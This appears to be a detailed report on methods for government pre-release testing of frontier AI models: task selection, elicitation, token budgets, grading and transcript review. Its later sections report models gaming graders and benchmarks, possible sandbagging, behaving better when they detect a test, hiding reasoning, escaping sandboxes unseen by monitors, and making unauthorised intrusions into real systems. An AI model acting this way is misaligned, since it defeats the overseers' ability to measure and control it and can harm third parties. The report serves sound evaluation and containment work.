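A fixed public list of tests lets outsiders find faulty tasks and assessors abroad repeat the test exactly. It also keeps scores from different years comparable, as long as the setup stays the same. But developers can train models on the list, deliberately or by accident, and it cannot include tasks that are dangerous to publish.

A secret pool avoids these problems, but outsiders then have to trust the assessor. AISI summarises a compromise suggested by Canada's AI Safety Institute, in which evaluators would explain the purpose and method of a test but withhold dangerous datasets and details of successful attacks on safeguards. The EU Code lets developers demonstrate reproducibility by releasing test data and code securely to the AI Office. An assessor could similarly give its tasks to a partner institute, and could publish a few retired tasks each year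 so that outsiders can judge their quality.

Using a secret task can expose it to the developer, because most assessors run tasks on the developer's own servers. If assessors use 50 tasks per assessment and never reuse them, 40 assessments need 2,000 tasks. At three days' work per task, that is 6,000 working days, or about 27 years of one person's time.

The assessor needs far fewer tasks if it keeps a separate log for each developer, because a task that has run on OpenAI's servers may still be new to Google. If the assessor uses each task only once per developer, a pool of 400 allows eight assessments for each of five developers, or 40 in all. This works only if tasks don't leak from one developer to another, for instance when staff change jobs. The assessor should therefore keep some tasks unused, and replace the pool early if scores on old tasks rise much faster than scores on new ones.

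Rotation also makes scores harder to compare, since one developer may get an easier selection of tasks. The assessor can reduce this problem by drawing a fixed number of tasks from each subject and level of difficulty, and by including some of the same tasks, called anchor tasks, in every selection.

### Who chooses

A committee of experts can match the tests to the threat models and explain its choices. But members may favour methods they helped invent, and a developer that knows the members may guess which tests they will pick. Committees also find it hard to drop a test they have used for years.

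Open submission, as in AITE, brings in people who know a subject far better than the assessor does. But submissions depend on who has data and time to spare, so some serious threats may attract none. Submitters also know the contents of their tasks, so the assessor should exclude any tasks a developer contributed when testing that developer's models.

A random draw from a sealed pool prevents anyone from choosing tasks to suit a particular model, but it can't make up for a poor pool. The assessor numbers the tasks and publishes a hash of the list before the model arrives, then selects tasks using a public random number, such as the result of a later lottery. An inspector can check the draw by repeating the selection.

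Combining the three is probably best. A committee would decide what to measure and the mix of difficulty, outside specialists would submit tasks, the assessor's staff would check them, and a random draw would select the tasks for each model. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* describes four ways to develop tests: by the government, with contractors, through grants to third parties, or by AI companies. Its two-step process uses nine criteria to identify capable and suitable developers. A shared method might use government staff or cleared contractors for tasks based on classified intelligence, and grants for most of the rest.

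NIST is also drafting a more flexible framework, AI 200-2, to help organisations build their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). This suits a hospital choosing software for its own use. But if every country were completely free to design its own pre-release tests, countries could not compare their tests with one another's.

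### Contesting a faulty task

Some tasks will be broken or have the wrong answer key, and developers need a way to challenge them. This is difficult when the tasks are secret, and there is no agreed procedure.

The assessor could tell the developer the subject of each task and whether the model solved it. The developer could then ask for a review on stated grounds, such as a tool that stopped responding. Someone who took no part in writing or running the task would examine it along with the transcript. If the task was faulty, the assessor would remove it from the results of every model that had been given it. A developer could see a task if it needed to in order to argue its case, but the assessor would then retire the task.

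Developers have no reason to report test faults that help them. In a capability test, a lower score makes the model look less dangerous, so developers will mainly challenge tasks that it solved. If the reviewer examined only those tasks, corrections would nearly always lower the score, so the reviewer should also check a random sample of the unchallenged tasks.

Suppose a model solves 27 of 50 tasks and the threshold is 50%. The developer challenges six of the solved tasks, and the reviewer finds that three are faulty, which leaves 24 of 47, or 51%. The random sample then reveals two unsolved tasks that were impossible. Without them the score is 24 of 45, or 53%, still over the threshold. If the method had set the threshold as a count of 25 tasks, the developer's challenge would have brought the model below it. The method should therefore state thresholds as percentages of the valid tasks,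 and require the assessor to run more tasks if the number of valid ones falls below a set minimum.

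## Drawing out what the model can do and scoring it

After choosing the tasks, the assessor has to find out how well the model can do them and then score the results fairly. Two public documents give non-binding advice on this. NIST AI 800-2 is still a draft. The best-practice document that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026 builds on that draft.

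NIST released AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It is mainly for technical staff at developers, outside evaluators and organisations that deploy AI. It has three parts, which cover setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The centre has meanwhile turned to human uplift studies, and NIST put *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) out for comment on 24 November.

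The Network's document excludes agent tasks, the building of new tests, tests of safeguards and propensity, expert assessments, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. These exclusions cover most of what a government wants to know before a release. They also rule out the hospital exercise, which is an agent task. Many of the document's practices still work for agents, and AISI says the Network will give particular attention to agents in its next guidance. For now, a government can follow part C, which covers running an evaluation, and add its own rules for harnesses and sealed-off test environments.

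### Writing the protocol

Part C starts with the protocol, which covers what tasks to include, how to word the prompts, how to run the model and how to score its output. The Network wants the scoring to be the same for every model. Prompts and settings can vary if the aim is to find out what a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly with another.

How much effort the assessor should put into elicitation depends on the threat model. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* points out that attackers differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing. The hospital gang could download a simple harness but probably couldn't build a sophisticated one. The assessor could therefore test the model with both. If the model succeeds only with the sophisticated harness, the danger is less immediate, but it would grow as soon as somebody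 published a similar harness.

AISI's list of techniques includes prompting the model to plan, giving it tools such as a command line, and generating several answers and choosing the best. An assessor can also have several copies of the model criticise one another's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Its researchers start from a baseline, run a pilot study, and report both failed and successful ideas.

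Early runs usually fail for mundane reasons. If a tool returns garbled text, the assessor should fix the tool. If the model keeps losing track of which computers it has already tried, the assessor can give it a file for notes, but if it still loses track in the final run, that counts as a limit of the model. The protocol should specify beforehand which faults justify repeating an attempt, so that staff can't repeat only the attempts whose results they dislike.

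### Splitting the tasks

The Network recommends dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap. Suppose an assessor has 200 tasks. (The numbers in this section's examples are invented unless they come from a named source.)

| Set | Network's suggestion | Of 200 tasks | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 tasks | 4 | Trying things by hand and seeing how the model behaves |
| Tuning | 70–80% | 147 | Comparing prompts, tools and settings |
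| Final | 20–30% | 49 | One run with the chosen settings, which gives the reported score |

Nobody should look at the final set during tuning. According to the Network, tuning on the tasks used for the reported score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

To see why, suppose staff try 20 equally good prompts, and the model has an even chance of solving any task with any of them. On 147 tasks, the standard deviation of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 147), or about 4 percentage points. The best of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations too high, so the winning prompt will score about 58%. On the 49 fresh tasks, it will average its true rate of 50%. If the threshold were 55%, an assessor that reported the tuning score could ask for a delay because of luck alone.

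The sets also must not share material. If ten tasks use the same simulated network, all ten belong in the same set, because staff who tune the harness on one of them learn something about the others.

The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets is usually what matters. In this example, a score from 49 tasks has a standard deviation of about 7 points. If a release decision depends on a threshold, it may be better to tune on 60 tasks and keep 136 for the final run, which reduces the standard deviation to about 4 points.

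The percentages work badly for the hospital test, which has only 12 networks. Holding back a quarter of them would leave only three for the final result. The assessor could instead tune mostly on the 50 public flag exercises, check the settings on two of the networks, and save the other ten for the final result. This would also expose fewer of the secret tasks to the developer.

### Settings to fix and record

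Tuning ends when the assessor fixes the settings for the final run. A record for the hospital test might look like this:

| Setting | Why it matters | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort (how much the model reasons before it answers or acts) | More effort generally improves results but costs more | Highest available |
| Token budget | A low cap stops long attempts before they can succeed | 20 million per attempt, with some attempts at 100 million |
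| Number of attempts | A model that fails once may succeed on a later try | 20 per network at the lower cap, 3 at the higher |
| Tools | The model can act only through the tools it has | Command line and file for notes, no internet |
| Safeguards | Refusals can hide an ability | Off (helpful-only version) |
| Provider and serving setup | The same model can perform differently on different servers | Developer's servers, full context length |
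| Sampling settings, such as temperature (the amount of randomness in choosing tokens) | They change how much answers vary | Developer's recommended values |

Results can vary even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how the provider batches requests, so the assessor needs to run several attempts per task at any temperature.

The number of attempts also affects what a score means. If a model succeeds in 10% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Evaluators call this pass@10. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed needs only one success, so pass@10 better reflects the risk. If a failed attempt would alert the target, the 10% success rate per attempt is more relevant.

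### How success rises with the budget

Evaluators used to lose little by setting a low token budget, because most models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. That changed with models released from November 2025 on. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported on tests that AISI and the company Irregular each ran on their own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed, and the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

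Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. The score at budget B is therefore about the score at a smaller budget A plus g × log₂(B/A), where g is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That increase in budget is 4.6 doublings, so g is about 5.4 points. At that rate, another 11 points would take two more doublings, to 200 million tokens. The formula cannot hold indefinitely because no score can exceed 100%.

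AISI cautioned that its samples were too small to estimate true success rates precisely and that the results covered only cyber tasks. But longer attacks show the same pattern. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI researchers tested seven models on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company. Using 100 million tokens instead of 10 million brought gains of up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

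AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends the work to other subjects. On software engineering benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. Extra tokens seem to help most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an attack.

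Low token budgets affect the longest tasks most. AISI found that agents use thousands of tokens on work that takes a person one minute, and millions on work that takes an hour. One of its simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The budget also changes estimates of a model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million.

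AISI has used a cap of 2.5 million tokens to track progress, because without it the success rates on its narrow cyber tasks are too high to calculate a time horizon. The cap is reasonable for comparing models over time, but a release decision requires results at much higher token budgets.

### When to stop spending

At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so the hospital gang's $1,000 would pay for roughly 100 attempts. Time will probably limit the assessor more than money. At a million tokens a minute, 20 full-length attempts on each of ten networks take almost three days with a cap of 20 million tokens and two weeks with a cap of 100 million. The record above uses both caps because three attempts per network at the higher cap add only about two days.

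Irregular has proposed cost per success as a guide, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose an assessor makes 20 attempts on one network at $0.20 per million tokens, and each attempt ends when the model succeeds or reaches the cap:

| Cap per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 1 of 20 | $20 | $20 |
| 20 million | 6 of 20 | $72 | $12 |
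| 50 million | 9 of 20 | $147 | $16 |
| 100 million | 11 of 20 | $249 | $23 |

As the token cap rises, the cost per success first falls, because very short attempts rarely succeed, and then rises, because the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests using the cap with the lowest cost per success to estimate capability without overspending, but that cap is too low for a safety decision. Here it is 20 million tokens, at which the model succeeds in 30% of attempts. At 100 million tokens it succeeds in 55%, and the gang could easily afford the $23 per success.

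A better rule is that the assessor can stop once the model crosses the threshold, even at a low token cap, because more tokens would not change the recommendation. Otherwise the assessor keeps doubling the cap until two doublings in a row add almost nothing to the score, or until the attempts cost more than the attacker could pay. That cost limit should be set somewhat above what the attacker can pay now, since an attempt that is too expensive this year may be affordable next year. If the testing window closes before either limit is reached, the report should give the score as a lower bound, and the assessor should not treat it as reassuring. AISI is working on something similar, a "minimum informative budget" at which a model stops reaching harder tasks.

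The assessor doesn't need a separate run for every row of such a table. It can run each attempt to the highest cap and note when the model succeeds, as long as the harness does not show the model its budget.

### Scoring the answers

In its early tests, AISI (2024) graded compliance (whether the model went along with a harmful request), correctness (whether it answered a question correctly) and completion (whether it finished a task). Each tends to need a different kind of scoring.

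Completion is often the easiest to score, because a program can check whether the model found the flag or reached the server. Even these checks need testing, since a strict one may reject a correct flag with a stray space after it. For open-ended answers, the experts' rubric must define what an answer needs to earn each mark. Graders can apply a criterion such as "names the faulty step and gives a correction that would work" much more consistently than vague levels such as "good" and "very good".

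Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that a safety evaluation should measure whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. Counting refusals does not measure this, because a model may open with an apology and then give most of the dangerous answer, or it may refuse an innocent question about the right dose of a medicine. The rubric therefore has to cover the whole response.

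When a language model does the grading, the Network says, assessors should validate its marks against human judgement on a representative sample. Overall agreement is a poor measure of this. Suppose an AI grader marks 300 answers, and experts independently mark a random 60 of them:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 18 | 2 |
| Experts fail | 6 | 34 |

The grader matches the experts on 52 of the 60 answers (87%), but it passes 24 answers and the experts pass only 20, so its pass rate is about 7 percentage points too high. If it passes 123 of all 300 answers (41%), a better estimate is 34%. This correction is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference, one of the techniques the Network mentions. It works only if the human-marked sample is random, and the sample's small size adds some uncertainty.

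Experts also disagree among themselves, so two of them should mark each answer in the sample separately. A grader that matches one expert 80% of the time may be doing well if the experts match each other only 82% of the time. If the experts agree much less than that, the rubric probably needs rewriting. An AI grader may also mark the same answer differently on different days, so the assessor should have it mark some answers twice.

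The Network tells evaluators to check graders for bias but does not ask them to hide which developer's model wrote an answer. A government method should require this. Staff would remove the names of models and developers, give each answer a random number, and mix answers from several models in one batch. If only one new model is under test, staff can mix its answers with those of an earlier model. Graders might still recognise a model by its style, and an AI grader might favour answers that resemble its own. To check for these problems, the assessor can ask human graders to guess the developer and can compare the AI grader's error across developers. If the AI grader is 7 points too generous to one developer and 1 point too harsh to another, it would be unfair to apply the same correction to both developers' scores.

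### Code and shared tools

For the next step, the evaluation code, the Network recommends clear version numbers, separate modules that the assessor can replace, and documentation of known limitations. In a version number such as 2.1.3, the first number changes when the design changes significantly, the second when the assessor adds or adjusts something, and the third when the assessor fixes a bug. A new scoring rule should usually change the first number, because old and new scores may no longer be comparable. Even a bug fix can change scores, so the assessor should rerun a few old attempts after each fix.

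Most assessors can use existing tools instead of writing all their own software. Inspect, which AISI released as open-source software in May 2024, runs multi-step tests, scores them and keeps detailed logs. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations. According to AISI, Apollo Research replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial, and METR has built its testing platform on Inspect. Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, also comes with public benchmarks and supports modular evaluations. The Network recommends such tools partly because they reduce errors in custom code.

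AISI's Engineering Playbook, released in mid-2026, covers the infrastructure around these tools. Its five layers are Evaluate (the testing framework), Isolate (containing a model that may do damage), Connect (managing and auditing calls to developers' models), Run (the researchers' machines, data and computing) and Scale (hosting the largest open-weight models). A new institute could save months by starting from the Playbook, but would still have to choose its own budgets, tools and scoring rules. A fault in widely shared software could also give several institutes the same wrong result.

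### Trial runs, the full run and debugging

The assessor should start with a few tasks, check that the harness records everything and that the scores are plausible, fix what is broken, and then try a somewhat larger run. It should move on to the final set only when these runs no longer reveal faults. It should also label each log by purpose, such as debugging, tuning or final, so that nobody later mixes a trial result into the reported score.

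The assessor keeps all inputs, outputs and actions from the full run, along with the AI grader's logs. It also records the model version, provider, settings and exact version of the code. Without these details, another assessor may not be able to interpret the logs.

Summary scores can hide serious faults, so the assessor keeps debugging throughout the run. Staff read transcripts, especially those of failed or odd attempts, and sort the failures into types such as refusals, formatting errors and misread instructions. They also look for cheating and signs that the model recognises the test, which need separate methods. If 14 of 200 attempts failed because a simulated server crashed, the assessor repairs the server, repeats those attempts under the protocol's rule for reruns and records the change. It should also check whether the same fault affected any successful attempts.

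### Catching a degraded copy

Sometimes a model scores lower than it should because the copy being tested is faulty. The provider may have compressed the weights by storing them with less precision, limited how much text the model can process at once, or used the wrong template for formatting conversations. Bugs in the software that runs the model can also weaken it. The model still answers fluently, so the assessor may mistake these faults for a lack of capability.

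Suppose a provider mistakenly cuts a model's context length to a tenth of what customers will get. The model still solves 43 of 50 flag exercises, because these are short. On the hospital networks it succeeds in only 2 of 20 attempts instead of 11, because it loses track of what it found earlier. The flag score looks normal, and staff could easily attribute the low network score to the difficulty of the task.

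The Network advises comparing results on the exploratory set with the developer's reported scores or other published evaluations, and investigating large discrepancies. But two to five tasks are too few to detect anything except a severe fault. If a properly working copy of the model solves 88% of tasks and a degraded copy solves 72%, the degraded copy will still solve all four tasks in a four-task set about 27% of the time. An unreleased model may also have no published scores.

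The assessor can instead ask the developer to run 200 public questions and a few long public tasks on the developer's reference copy, and to hand over the answers, scores and settings. The assessor then runs the same questions and tasks through its own connection. The long tasks matter because short questions would miss the fault in this example. Repeating a smaller version of the check halfway through testing and at the end would show whether the provider had changed anything in the meantime. If the scores differ by more than chance explains, the assessor should pause the final run until the developer finds the cause, and repeat any attempts made on the faulty copy.

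## Handling models that recognise or cheat on tests

An assessor can choose good tasks, use a sound harness and check its grader, and still get a misleading score because the model treats the test differently from real work. The model may recognise that it is in a test (evaluation awareness) or deliberately underperform (sandbagging). It may also cheat, which means scoring without doing the task the assessor had in mind, for instance by finding the answer online. The effect on the result depends on what the test measures:

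| | Capability tests | Propensity tests |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | Little effect if the model still does its best | Usually makes the model look safer, but can make it look worse if it believes nobody can get hurt |
| Sandbagging | Score too low | Is itself a behaviour these tests look for |
| Cheating | Score too high | Is itself a behaviour these tests look for |

### How often models notice a test

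In December 2026, the UK institute AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), also gives this figure. The model may have considered the possibility without believing it. To interpret the figure, an assessor would also need the rate in ordinary use, because a model that considers this possibility just as often during real work cannot easily distinguish tests from real work.

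In November, Anthropic made a narrower measurement of the same model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the investigator could connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, and 43% of transcripts scored that high. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The post objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

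That makes Anthropic's more reassuring results hard to interpret. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The drop could be due to better training or to the model noticing more tests. AISI and Anthropic had already disagreed in October about which of these explained the better behaviour of models newer than Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

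*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment suggesting that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. The experiment placed Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, in an environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The post calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and compared the two prompts in a single environment.

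There is less evidence of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. By December 2025, AISI had found that models could underperform when prompted to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). That finding is a year old and predates the current models.

### How often models cheat

CAISI's report on cheating, which NIST published in late 2025, describes two kinds. In solution contamination, an agent finds information during the test that it would not have in the real situation. (This is separate from contamination of the training data.) In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scorer without solving the task. CAISI searched its old test logs with an AI reviewer, and staff then confirmed each successful case:

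| Test set | How the model cheated | Successful cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 flag exercises | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3. o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 software bugs | Read a newer version of the code, with the bug already fixed | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the automatic checks without a real fix | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench, 15 known software flaws | Caused the required effect without using the intended flaw | Several models, often on the same tasks |

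The cheating rates on SWE-bench Verified are 1% or less, too low to change most conclusions. But they come from 2025 models, and the reviewer may have missed cases. Attempts were much more common than successes. All 14 models that CAISI checked on Cybench tried to guess a flag at least once, though no guess succeeded.

Newer models still cheat on tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, found that every model it covered tried to cheat in some cyber tests. When AISI asked them afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, and many had not mentioned it in their written reasoning. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. According to NIST, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic had found that more capable models cheated more, but they used deliberately impossible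 versions of common benchmarks. How a developer trains a model probably affects cheating as much as the model's capability does.

### Counting a cheated attempt

Suppose a model reaches the hospital's records server in 12 of 20 attempts, but three of those successes used a password that the test's designers had left behind. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented.) If the assessor counts those three as failures, the score is 9 of 20, or 45%. If it discards them, the score is 9 of 17, or 53%. CAISI suggests discarding such attempts when cheating is rare and automatically counting them as failures when it is common. For a release decision, the assessor should instead remove the password and repeat the three attempts, because a model that took a shortcut might also have succeeded without it. If there is no time to repeat them, the report should give both scores.

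The assessor should discount a success only if it relied on a shortcut that exists because of the test. If the model gets in through a weakness that the designers overlooked but that real hospitals also have, the success should count, because an attacker could do the same.

The model also needs accurate rules. CAISI found that it had never told models not to look up Cybench walkthroughs, while its CVE-Bench prompt banned research that it considered legitimate. NIST recommends stating only the rules the assessor will enforce, and enforcing them through transcript review or an AI judge. A method could also include a few impossible tasks, since any apparent success on them must be a cheat or a scoring error. Such tasks need strong containment, because when AISI accidentally set an unsolvable exercise, the model tried to get into the institute's own test infrastructure.

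### Realistic tasks and paired versions

Small details can reveal that a model is being tested. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) reports that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, showed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which researchers noticed only later. Inconsistent data and unrealistic tool responses can also reveal a test (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). To find such clues, an assessor can mix test transcripts with ones from real use and ask another model to tell them apart and explain how. This catches accidental clues, but the model under test may detect clues the other model misses. Some tasks, such as breaking into a hospital, are also implausible however well the assessor builds them, because few real users ask an agent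 to do them.

The assessor can measure the effect of awareness by running each task in two versions, one of which explicitly states that it is a test. A large difference, like Fable 5.2's, shows that the model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. A small difference is harder to interpret, because the model may suspect a test even in the unmarked runs. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and in 5% when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of the unmarked runs, it will misbehave in 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5% of them, compared with 5% of the marked runs. The assessor would then measure a difference of 2.5 percentage points, although the real effect is 25.

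A more direct method is to edit the model's reasoning during a run. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes such an experiment with OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. But this method needs access that most outside assessors lack, and it can only remove reasoning that the model has written down.

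### Comparing versions to find hidden ability

An assessor that suspects sandbagging can fine-tune a copy of the model on correct solutions to a few tasks, then retest it on different tasks. Suppose the score rises from 9 out of 50 to 31. The training might have taught the model something new, so the assessor gives the same training to an older model that also started at 9. If the older model reaches only 12, the new model probably had the ability all along. The method works only if someone can supply correct solutions, which may be impossible for tasks beyond what human experts can do.

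Dubois and colleagues describe a case in which unexpectedly low Cybench scores prompted researchers to read the transcripts. They found that the agent had called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. Testing a helpful-only version of the model would avoid such refusals, but a model that sandbags for some other reason might do so in both versions, so equal scores do not rule out sandbagging. Evaluators also have reason to look more closely when a model solves hard tasks but fails much easier ones.

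In December 2025, AISI used an auditing game to test ten ways of detecting sandbagging, but there is still no agreed procedure. It makes sense to reserve fine-tuning for cases where a low score would lead the government to drop its objections to a release.

### Reviewing the transcripts

Dubois and colleagues, who come mainly from AISI but include researchers from CAISI and METR, set out a procedure for transcript review:

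1. Define the question, such as whether the scores reflect real ability.
2. Put the logs in a searchable database, with the settings and score for each run.
3. Read some transcripts in full, choosing some at random and others because they look odd, such as a success after suspiciously few steps.
4. Turn the question into specific signals that a reviewer can look for.
5. Build a scanner, an automatic tool that searches every transcript for those signals, and check it against human judgement.
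6. Analyse the results statistically.

The scanner can be a keyword search or a language model. In the Cybench example, a search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found some refusals but missed others that were worded differently. In the NIST post, CAISI advises starting with a scanner that flags too much, having staff check what it finds, and then tightening the criteria. Its scanners became much more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count. CAISI also combines several AI reviewers because each makes occasional mistakes.

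Staff should also check a random sample of the transcripts that the scanner did not flag. Suppose the scanner flags 30 of 400 transcripts and staff confirm cheating in 18. They then read 60 of the other 370, chosen at random, and find one more case. Scaled up to all 370, that is about six missed cases, so the best estimate of the total is 24 rather than 18. The estimate is rough because the adjustment relies on a single case.

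Long runs are difficult to review even with these tools. *Transect* (2026) describes software that condenses a transcript into an outline of what the agent did, with links to the original text. A transcript reveals a loophole only if a model uses it, so a clean review does not prove that the task is sound.

Above all, reviewers cannot read reasoning that a model does not write down. In AISI's latest tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. An absence of suspicious reasoning is therefore becoming weaker evidence that a model has not recognised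 or cheated on a test.

### White-box checks

Apollo Research argues that evaluators should assume models are always aware of tests, and should look for signs of that awareness in the models' activations. One tool for this is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from contrasting prompts, such as obvious tests and ordinary requests. Anthropic studied its Mythos Preview model using probes and a tool that translates activations into text. It found signs of unvoiced awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model voiced awareness in 0.8%. Apollo also cites a later result in which Anthropic used a different translation tool and found signs of awareness 16% of the time, although the model never voiced any. These methods measure different things, so the assessor should report which one it used and should not treat the highest figure as the true rate.

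Researchers can also steer a model by suppressing the activity associated with awareness of being tested, then repeating the test. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of bad behaviour increased. This comes closer than a paired prompt to showing how a model would behave if it suspected nothing. But suppressing one pattern may disturb others, so the assessor should also suppress an unrelated pattern of similar strength and check whether behaviour changes just as much. A probe can also fail, for instance by detecting the style of its training prompts instead of awareness.

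Apollo wants outside evaluators to get any steering tools that the developer used in its own tests. This is reasonable because evaluators without those tools cannot check a developer's claim that test awareness makes little difference. A method could require white-box checks whenever a reassuring propensity result would affect a release decision, and otherwise require the report to state that nobody looked for unvoiced awareness.

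### Containing the model

A capable agent can do real damage during a test, so the method has to include containment. An AISI test led to an attempted supply-chain attack by Mythos 5 in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

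Awareness of the test did not make Mythos 5 safer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation.

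Other incidents began with mistakes in the setup. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One outside partner had built all the tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed some transcripts, and the fourth case, from January, was discovered only in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. OpenAI's agents had also left a test environment before they broke into Hugging Face.

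These cases suggest some rules for isolation:

- Block internet access by default, at a level of the network that the model cannot change. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and lets cyber tests reach only approved sites and software packages.
- Before every series of runs, try to reach the outside world from inside the environment, even if a contractor says that it is sealed.
- Keep real credentials, the scorer and the answer key out of the environment.
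- Tell the model accurately which systems it may attack and whether anything it can reach is real.

Isolating a model from the internet can make a test less realistic and may lower the model's capability score, because a real attacker would have internet access. Testers can replace some of what the model loses by giving it a stored copy of useful websites. They should list the missing tools in their report.

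Live monitoring is a second line of defence. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45% of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that was given only its actions, according to 凤凰网科技. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all runs (36% × 45%). An assessor therefore needs network alarms that work independently of the AI monitor, and staff who can stop a run at any hour.

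When an agent escapes its test environment, the assessor should stop all similar tests, preserve the logs, and tell the affected organisation within a day. Soon afterwards, it should tell the developer and any other assessor using the same environment, because they may have the same fault. It should also search old transcripts, as the January case shows. AISI published its first report on 4 August, about a week after logging the incident, which is a reasonable target for a public account. The findings should also inform the assessment of the model. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

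### What a behavioural test can still support

If a model reaches the records server and the transcript shows no cheating, it is able to do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested. Harmful behaviour during a test also counts as evidence, although it may occur more or less often in real use. A low capability score is weaker evidence because the model may have been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The score is more convincing if a fine-tuned version and a helpful-only version of the model score similarly.

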